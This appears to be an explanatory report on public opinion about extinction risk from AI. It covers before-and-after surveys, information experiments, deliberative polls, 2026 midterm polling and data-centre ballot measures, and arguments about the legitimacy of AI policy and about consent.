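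Trusting an expert seems to be enough for an informed opinion about how large the risk is, provided the person has a reason for the trust that doesn't depend on the expert's conclusion. It is a weaker basis for choosing a policy, because that choice also depends on how a measure would work and what its drawbacks would be. Pollsters could find out how many people trust an expert in this way by asking whose judgement they rely on, why, and whether they would change their minds if that person did. The last question would identify people who would look for another expert instead, and so aren't relying on the first one's judgement.

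## How views change when people learn more or deliberate

People who read or hear warnings about AI tend to become somewhat more worried, at least for the rest of the study session. But no published study seems to show what a representative group would think about extinction from AI after hearing both sides in full and having time to discuss them. A deliberative poll could show this, but those on AI so far have covered subjects such as chatbots, AI agents and consumer protection.

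### What experiments can show

People who know a lot about AI also differ from other people in other ways, so comparing their views doesn't show what effect the knowledge has. An information experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who reads a text, so readers and non-readers start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. If the readers are more worried afterwards, and the gap is too large to be chance, the text caused it.

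If the text gives only the case for danger, though, the experiment tests persuasion rather than understanding. To find out whether people would still worry once they understood the dispute, a researcher needs to randomly assign them to read the case for danger, the case against it, both, or neither. Suppose 30% of those who read neither see a high risk of extinction, compared with 45% of those who read only the case for danger. If 44% of those who read both see a high risk, the opposing case has barely weakened the warning's effect. If only 31% do, it has removed nearly all of that effect.

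Message tests show even less about what people understand. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, respondents saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. This ranks the messages by appeal, so a warning about extinction could come last even if every respondent believed it.

### A book talk at Harvard

The most detailed before-and-after figures on people's views of extinction from AI come from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 minutes from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results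 in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 40–60% | 60–80% |
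| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Strongly agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

Kestin and Soares report that the median, using the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because a median can jump by a whole range when a few people near the middle choose the next one up. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose by 6 points, which is a better summary. The estimates also depend on the assumption that nobody restrains the companies, so they are not forecasts of what will happen.

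This audience was very different from the general public. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023. 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

The study had no control group, though this matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a talk urging them to. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and the average would be too high if people unimpressed by the talk were more likely to leave early.

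Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues, for example that language models might understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Soares answered them, but no sceptic was there to reply, so the event was closer to a test of persuasion than to a balanced debate.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most often. Of those 15, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimates and one lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. We would expect this if most of the others had already heard the arguments.

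However, the people who already knew the arguments did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers. We would expect them to if hearing the case for danger permanently raised people's estimates. The effect may fade, or people who read more may also find good replies to the arguments. Or the newcomers who chose to attend an evening talk on human extinction may have been more worried than most people new to the subject. The surveys can't separate these explanations. People rated their prior knowledge only after Soares's talk, which may have changed how much they thought they had known.

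### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

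Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by a quarter of a point if one person in four moved up one step and nobody else moved. The researchers realised that this question might mix up how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in later experiments.

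The results on immediate harms were mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the critics. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce about 3.5 false positives on average if none were true (69 × 0.05). After they corrected for this, the drop in the second experiment narrowly missed statistical significance.

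The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points (0.42 minus 0.11, divided by two), so any distraction seems to be small. In every group, people rated immediate harms from AI as more likely than existential ones.

But rating scales let people give high ratings to both extinction and misinformation, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals, but leaves open whether warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

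### Do the effects last?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and passed a comprehension test. Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change was about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times as likely if the reading had an effect as if it had none. This is very strong evidence of an effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

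The result on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question most closely related to extinction, was inconclusive. The researchers also asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after, so the change in questions could explain some of the apparent loss of confidence in testing.

AI experts' views seem harder to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that experts who read material on AI safety became only slightly more concerned, and the increase could have been due to chance.

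None of these studies reports a later survey of the same people, so they don't show whether the effects last. A change that disappears within a week would matter little for policy, unless people kept hearing the same warnings. Reading five headlines or a few articles is also much less exposure than months of news, so these results could understate the effect of repeated exposure.

### How a deliberative poll works

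The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. It goes further than an information experiment because participants hear competing arguments and can question them. A full version has seven steps.

1. Researchers invite a random sample of the population. Volunteers who came forward on their own would mostly be people who already cared about the issue.
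2. Everyone answers a baseline survey before learning what the briefing says.
3. Participants read a briefing that people on different sides have checked for accuracy and balance.
4. They discuss it in small groups, usually with a moderator who keeps anyone from dominating.
5. The groups put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
6. Participants answer the baseline questions again.
7. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating.

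The researchers then calculate

effect of deliberating = change among participants − change among controls

For instance, if reassuring news lowers the share of the control group who see a high risk of extinction from 40% to 36%, while the share among participants falls from 40% to 30%, deliberation accounts for 6 points of the participants' 10-point fall.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises earlier research by Fishkin and others, which found that when people deliberate, average opinion often changes substantially, participants learn measurable amounts, and supporters of opposing parties can move closer together on complicated policy questions. This last finding does not extend to issues that are mostly symbols of political identity. Extinction from AI was probably still a policy question for most Americans in early 2026, but it may have become less so since Trump called it a hoax.

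### What people have deliberated about

Researchers and governments have held more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar events worldwide, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. In a citizens' assembly, members chosen partly by lottery write recommendations together, whereas a deliberative poll measures each person's opinion separately.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run most of the deliberative polls on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) and the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describe its work with Meta, the owner of Facebook, on public views of AI chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, two forums on chatbots and agents brought together 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India. Participants were open to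 various uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed.

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held an Industry-Wide Forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, where 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action.

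| Deliberation | Participants | Subject | Where the agenda came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | AI agents | Questions the AI industry was considering |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies, October 2025 | 202 from across the US and 52 from Colorado | Algorithms that make decisions about people | Proposals in Colorado's AI law |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 in French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general | The members |

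The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the companies wanted feedback on complex questions they faced in developing AI agents. A company can learn something useful by asking how an agent should behave, but participants who thought nobody should build such agents had little opportunity to make that the topic of discussion. The lab had academics and nonprofit groups check the briefing, which protects against slanted facts but doesn't broaden the range of questions discussed.

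The October 2025 poll took its proposals from a more public source, a Colorado law on the use of algorithms in areas such as work, housing and healthcare, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The poll also had control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. At these sample sizes, a difference between participants and controls has a margin of error of about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado, so only large effects would be clear.

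None of these deliberations seems to have covered extinction or permanent dictatorship. Neither topic appears in the titles in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, and the Taiwan deliberation was about using AI to protect the integrity of information.

The Swiss assembly is the most interesting case because its 40 members could have raised either extinction or permanent dictatorship. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes four days of learning and discussion in Lausanne, organised with the University of Geneva. Of 734 residents surveyed beforehand, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were that concerned about job losses. About 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI when asked for up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy.

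Yet the members organised their 20 proposals around the role of the state, education, work, labelling and responsible practices. In a general message, they asked for limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own, which was the closest they came to addressing loss of control. What they learned may have reassured them, or they may have thought a Swiss assembly could do more about schools than about superintelligence. Fears that people report in a survey don't always appear in the proposals they write, even when they have four days to deliberate.

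Some people want assemblies to take on larger questions. In June 2026, the University of Edinburgh published a report recommending a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for Britain. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Such an assembly would almost certainly have to discuss extinction.

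### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project uses a quicker method in its Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys with some features of deliberation. Participants answer questions, explain their answers in their own words and vote on each other's explanations. The organisation then looks for statements with support in every demographic group it measures, so that a large group can't outvote the rest.

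In the ninth round, for example, at least 45% of every group agreed that humans should make decisions because humans are the ones affected by them. Among people who said a personalised AI report would make them more likely to take part in a community decision, at least half of every group agreed that they needed information first to be sure their decision was reasonable. This method can reveal reasons a pollster would not have thought to offer. But participants don't spend a weekend with a briefing and opposing experts, so their answers are closer to a thoughtful first reaction than to informed opinion.

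The Dialogues also can't represent the world or any one country. The ninth round averaged 16 participants in each of its 69 countries, and even a random sample of 16 has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The organisation recruits through Prolific, so everyone needs reliable internet access, and participants tend to be young and urban. Weighting could give older participants more influence, but it couldn't add people who have never been online. The organisation publishes a score for how representative each round is and says it is looking for regional patterns rather than precise national figures.

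### Objections to deliberative polls

Whoever writes the briefing for a deliberation can influence what participants conclude. A briefing on extinction could be accurate in every sentence and still frighten people by spending ten pages on how AI might escape control and one on why it might not. It helps to have both believers and sceptics check the briefing, but sceptics disagree with each other. Some think superintelligence is far away, some think it is near but easy to control, and others consider the whole subject a distraction. Holding a weekend event on extinction also suggests to participants that somebody takes the risk seriously. Researchers can measure some of this influence by giving groups different briefings that the advisers all consider fair. If the groups reach similar views, the choice of briefing mattered little.

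A second worry is that people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse. The Swiss organisers published unusually good figures on this. They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 completed the survey and 177 (2.5%) were willing and available to attend.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Attended (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or equivalent education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
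| On the right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The organisers gave some volunteers a higher chance of selection, so the group had fewer graduates than the survey did, though people on the right were still somewhat underrepresented. They could not correct for traits they had not measured, and they suspect that many people ignored the letter because they felt they knew too little about AI. If researchers choose at random which volunteers deliberate and use the rest as a control group, they can accurately measure how deliberation affects volunteers, even if volunteers are unusual. They would still have to guess whether other people would react in the same way.

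Group discussion might also make people more extreme, especially if worried people make each other more worried. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which discussion brought the most extreme opinions in each group closer together, whether or not participants had prepared with an AI system. But a group's opinions can converge and still become more extreme overall. For example, a group whose estimates of the chance of extinction range from 10% to 50% could converge on 45%. A better safeguard is to assign people to groups at random, so that few groups start out one-sided, and then check whether the groups that started out more worried raised their estimates more than the others.

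### A deliberative poll on extinction

A poll that tested whether people still fear extinction from AI after getting balanced information would need a funder with no stake in the result, which rules out AI companies and campaign groups. The pollster could recruit 1,800 people from a random sample of addresses, inviting them to discuss "an important national issue" so that people who love or dread AI would be no more likely than others to accept. After a baseline survey, the pollster would randomly split them into three groups of 600. The first would read a briefing and deliberate for a weekend with experts on hand, the second would only read the briefing, and the third would do neither. Comparing the first two groups would show what discussion and experts add to reading.

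The main question would be how likely AI is to cause human extinction within the next 30 years, with answer options ranging from "no chance" to "more than 50%", plus "don't know". Researchers who consider extinction a serious danger and researchers who don't would each write half of the briefing, then reply in writing to the other half. A random half of the participants would read the sceptics' half first. After answering the main question a second time, everyone would take a short test on facts that both sides accept, since the study couldn't measure informed opinion if the deliberation had taught people nothing.

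The pollster should not ask participants to vote on the correct probability, because researchers can't settle that question and participants won't be able to in a weekend. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are especially suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear. The poll could therefore also ask participants the highest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for faster medical progress, and whether they would choose safety standards or a pause if they could have only one.

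People who have discussed something together tend to end up with similar answers, so 600 deliberators provide less information than 600 separate respondents. With groups of 12 and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same group, the design effect is

1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.55

The effective sample size is then about 387 rather than 600, and the difference between deliberators and controls has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large drop in the share who put the chance above 5%, but not a small one.

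All three groups should answer again six months later. Deliberation would have left the fear largely unchanged if deliberators were then about as likely as controls to put the chance above 5%, and if the side they read first made little difference. But the overall share above 5% could stay the same even if many people changed their minds in opposite directions. The pollster should therefore calculate the share of deliberators who crossed the 5% line in either direction and subtract the share of controls who did, since some people change their answers even without deliberating.

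With funding for another 600 people, the pollster could have them spend a weekend deliberating about permanent dictatorship instead of extinction. If they became as worried about extinction as the first group, that worry would probably come from two days of talking about AI disasters rather than from the arguments about extinction.

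## How much AI risk counts in elections and in lawmaking

Even if people still feared extinction after hearing both sides and thinking it over, their fear might have little effect on policy. Politicians pay most attention to opinions that could lose them votes, and few Americans seem to have chosen a candidate in 2026 because of AI. Data centres mattered more in that year's elections, but mainly because of local problems such as water use, noise and electricity bills.

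### Why a small group can outweigh a majority

Polls on support for a policy don't measure salience, or how much the issue matters to people. A politician deciding how to vote on a bill needs to know both. Roughly,

votes at risk = share of voters who hold a view × share of them who would change their vote over it

In an invented example, 70% of voters want stricter AI rules, and 1 in 100 of them would abandon a politician who opposed the rules. Another 10% dislike the rules, and 1 in 5 of them would abandon a politician who supported them. A politician would lose 0.7% of voters by opposing the rules and 2% by supporting them, so one who cared only about re-election would side with the 10%. People who care intensely about an issue are also more likely to donate, write to their representatives and vote in primaries, where turnout is low.

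### The voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher

The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reported that 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

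By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely (2 / 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 / 73). Rounding or chance could explain the difference, so expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made people little or no more likely to treat it as a top issue. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two did not call extinction likely, so most of them presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

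The headline's claim that the 25% "don't care" is too strong, because that group would include someone who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare.

One explanation is that the belief is shallow. People may call extinction "likely" when prompted, then forget about it when asked what matters to them. The similar figures of 7% and 5% fit this explanation, but they also fit a sincere belief that people see no way to act on.

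People may also rank AI low because they feel powerless. In December 2025, about 66% of US adults were only slightly or not at all confident that the government could make progress on the country's important problems in the coming year (AP, *These are Americans' biggest priorities for the government in 2026*, 2025). Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in the midterms, said voters were angry that the world seemed less and less in their control (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But general pessimism about government can't explain why AI ranks so low, because voters still give the cost of living a high priority. For powerlessness to explain it, they would have to feel especially powerless over AI, perhaps because they think no government can stop it or because the candidates don't differ on it.

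Jain favours the third explanation, that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that Jain's colleagues consider most exposed to AI. Jain compared AI with abortion, because polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular but had not shown, before it happened, how badly it would hurt Republicans. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, far fewer people expected extinction within 10 years than within 50, so many of The Argument's 27% may also have had a distant event in mind.

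Distance seems the best supported of the three explanations, though the evidence is indirect. To distinguish between them, a pollster could ask everyone who thinks extinction likely when they expect it and whether new laws could prevent it, then compare how they rank AI as an issue. If distance is the main reason, people who expect extinction within ten years should rank AI much higher than those who expect it after fifty. If powerlessness is the main reason, people who think laws could help should rank AI higher than those who don't. If the belief is shallow, neither answer should affect the ranking much, and many people should no longer call extinction likely when the pollster asks again a few months later.

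An experiment could test more directly whether people rank AI low because they feel powerless to affect it. The pollster would tell a random half of the sample about a real AI safety bill and which local candidates supported it, then ask everyone to rank the issues. If that half ranked AI higher than the other half did, it would suggest that some people had ignored AI because they saw no way to vote on it.

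### How AI ranked by the midterms

The Argument's poll came before the alarming news of July and September 2026. In later polls, measures of AI's importance to voters ranged from 1% to 44%, mostly because the questions differed.

| Poll in 2026 | What voters were asked | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | Their two most important issues | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, published in October | Whether each issue was very important to their vote | 44% |
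| AP-NORC, before the midterms | Whether new AI laws should be among the next Congress's highest priorities | About 40% |
| AP Voter Poll, at the midterms | Whether AI was a "crucial" factor | About 25% |
| Cygnal, after the midterms | What drove their vote | 1% |

The 44% comes from the least demanding measure, because voters could call as many issues very important as they liked. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives figures for 16 issues, which add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. The economy came first, at 84%, and AI came eleventh. AI was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates for Congress and 34% of those who preferred Republicans.

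About 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be one of the highest priorities for Congress, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. Roughly as many chose investigating the Trump administration, while about 8 in 10 chose lowering the cost of living and about 7 in 10 chose ending the war with Iran.

In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about 6 in 10 expected AI to do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called AI a crucial factor (Times Leader, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies*). About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026)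 similarly reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped Gallup's list.

The 1% comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, whose founder Brent Buchanan said AI was the lowest-ranked option. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters can want a crackdown on AI companies without choosing a candidate for that reason.

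None of these questions measures how many people would change their vote over AI. A pollster could estimate that by asking people to choose between two imaginary candidates whose party and positions vary at random. Candidates who favour AI rules and those who oppose them would then be alike on average in other ways, so the gap in their support would show how much the issue affects people's votes.

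### What people were voting about

In the midterms, AI appeared on the ballot mainly through measures on data centres. On 3 November, voters chose to limit or oppose data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 restrictive measures, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that favoured data centres. Nine of the 41 were non-binding.

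These results show how strongly people in those places felt, but the places were not representative of the country. By Bonatesta's descriptions, 21 of the contests were in Ohio, where companies had more than 200 data centres planned or under construction. Voters there wanted lower electricity bills and less noise, pollution and water use, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In Trenton, 80% voted to ban large data centres, which people could reasonably support even if they thought AI was perfectly safe.

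In TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers describe their August 2026 national survey, which asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI proven safe before any large-scale use. Any answers that expressed fear of extinction were probably in that 13%.

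It is harder to tell whether data centres changed many votes. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation, because American networks have often shared exit-poll data. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

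In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This is some evidence that opposition to data centres affects how people vote. But people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he defended them.

Campaign groups have an interest in claiming that their issue won votes. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centres among battleground voters. Hart Research conducted that poll for Climate Power, whose president had called the issue a "huge opportunity" for candidates. The figure may be accurate, but it doesn't measure how many votes the issue won, since many voters who preferred Democrats on data centres would have backed them anyway.

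Young union members in Michigan told Mamo about a separate worry, that they would spend years training and go into debt only for AI to take the work. This fear is closer to people's lives than extinction, and a candidate can respond to it with familiar promises about training or layoffs.

During the campaign, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff, who won comfortably, spoke of technology leaders building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. But no published exit-poll result isolates extinction as a reason for voting. The best available figure is The Argument's 2% from June, and some of those people may have ranked AI highly because of their jobs. Two percent could still decide a close race if enough of them were willing to change sides.

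### How opinion reaches lawmakers

Politicians can learn from published polls what most people prefer, but little about who would act on those preferences. Letters, calls and public meetings are a better guide to that because they take effort, but they overrepresent organised groups. The ballot measures in Ohio came partly from one such group, a coalition of lawyers and residents that helped more than a dozen communities draft them. The coalition is now collecting signatures to put a ban on large data centres in the state constitution.

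The United States has no national referendums, so people worried about extinction have to persuade Congress, where they compete with campaign money from the AI industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that by September 2026, donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz had put $125 million into Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. Public First Action, which wants stricter regulation and is separate from the London pollster Public First, had raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic.

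The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and the pro-regulation side spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost. Across the midterms, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by its rival. This difference is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats.

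Campaign spending didn't reliably win politicians' agreement, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. Perhaps they worried that voters would hold the support against a candidate.

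But opponents of regulation need fewer allies than supporters do. A bill must pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Forty-one senators can therefore block a law that most voters, most of the House and most of the Senate want.

Lawmakers also act on their own guesses about what voters think. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but he halted new permits for data centres before the election, which he still lost. Mamo took the halt as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen Abbott's private polling. After the midterms, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". If Cygnal's 1% is roughly right, Casar may be overestimating how many people voted because of AI.

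There seems to be no published study of how accurately officials estimate public opinion on AI. The closest evidence is about officials' own opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

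Many of these officials shared the public's worries, with 83% expecting more surveillance and 53% expecting threats to American democracy between 2025 and 2050. But 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Most also thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. By 2026 many local governments were deciding whether to allow data centres, although officials might not count that as a decision about AI.

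Researchers could ask legislators what share of their voters want mandatory safety standards and what share would change their vote over the issue, then survey voters in each district to check those estimates. Better polls would help legislators who underestimate support. Legislators who already know that support is high but correctly expect no one to vote on the issue would still have little electoral reason to act after seeing better polls.

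### Public preferences and what governments did

In the polls, most Americans wanted binding safety standards, and fewer wanted a pause. At the national level, they got a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor. These measures resemble what the public asked for, but courts can't enforce them.

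New York went further with the law Bores wrote, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Developers do not need the state's approval before releasing a model, although most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models.

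Those who consider government unresponsive can point out that most voters already wanted slower AI development in 2023, and that majorities of both parties have since supported mandatory standards. Waiting until more people vote on the issue could also be disastrous. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI salient to voters. Extinction would leave no government to tighten the rules afterward, as one can after a plane crash. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, similarly thinks lawsuits could address some specific harms from AI but not an existential risk.

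The case for government caution is that the polls settle so little. Most voters did not rank AI laws among Congress's highest priorities, and support for a ban fell sharply when people could choose standards instead. Even with a majority for "standards", legislators would still have to decide what to test, who should test it and what to do about a model that fails. A hurried law could require useless paperwork or protect large companies from smaller competitors. Mamo also warned against treating local opposition to data centres as a mandate for a national ban, because some areas want the investment.

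Caution is a good reason not to pass a ban based on these polls. It is a weaker reason to go without binding national standards, which have much broader support and which Congress could introduce gradually and revise. Politicians can ignore that support partly because few voters treat AI as a top issue, but that doesn't mean they should. Few voters would name aircraft safety as one of their top two issues either, yet nearly all expect the government to inspect planes.

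## Whether public opinion can make AI policy legitimate

A government that ignores a large majority on AI safety standards may be making a mistake, but its policy isn't automatically illegitimate. Nor does a good poll result make a policy legitimate. Someone who defends an AI law by pointing to public support could be making any of these claims:

- The law matches what people want.
- People authorised the way legislators made it, for example by electing them.
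- The law will have good results.

Opinion polls are direct evidence only of whether a policy matches what the public wants, not of whether it was properly adopted or will work. Real policies often meet one of these standards without the others. The White House accord of September 2026 resembles what most Americans told pollsters they wanted, but no legislature voted on it. Elected legislators did pass New York's RAISE Act, which requires less of AI companies than most voters seem to want. A law could also be popular and properly passed but still fail, for instance because inspectors tested for the wrong dangers.

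Polls can also measure what some social scientists call legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief that their rulers have a right to rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Political philosophers mostly use it to mean that rulers really have that right, which people can be wrong about. Suppose a permanent dictatorship used AI to control everything its subjects read, and 95% of them told pollsters they approved. Its policies would match public opinion only because the regime had shaped that opinion, and nobody could have voted against the regime.

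Philosophers disagree about where a real right to rule comes from. John Locke thought it came from the consent of the governed. Others think it comes from procedures that give everyone an equal say, or from good results. Campaigners who quote polls usually claim democratic legitimacy, which requires more than good results.

Public attitudes may still matter in themselves. *Legitimacy as Affirmation* argues that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use its power over them. But affirming a state is different from telling a pollster that one favours safety standards. In an election, every adult citizen can normally vote, voters know the result will bind them, and they can remove the winner later. A pollster's thousand respondents have no authority to commit anyone else, and few would expect their answers to count as a decision.

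### The consent argument

Some critics use public opinion to argue that AI companies need people's permission and don't have it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump the car across a drawbridge that has begun to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström points out that the head of an AI company has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives may be at risk.

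The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their agreement.
2. Companies that try to build superintelligence expose everyone to a grave risk.
3. Most people have not agreed to this.
4. Therefore, the companies may not go ahead.

The first premise is familiar from medicine. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent essential in medical research (*Informed Consent*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies a similar idea to governments. In February 2026 he accused them of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being (Fortune, 2026).

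People who think the chance of extinction is negligible will reject the second premise. The premise is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the 5% median estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, even though that estimate also includes permanent disempowerment.

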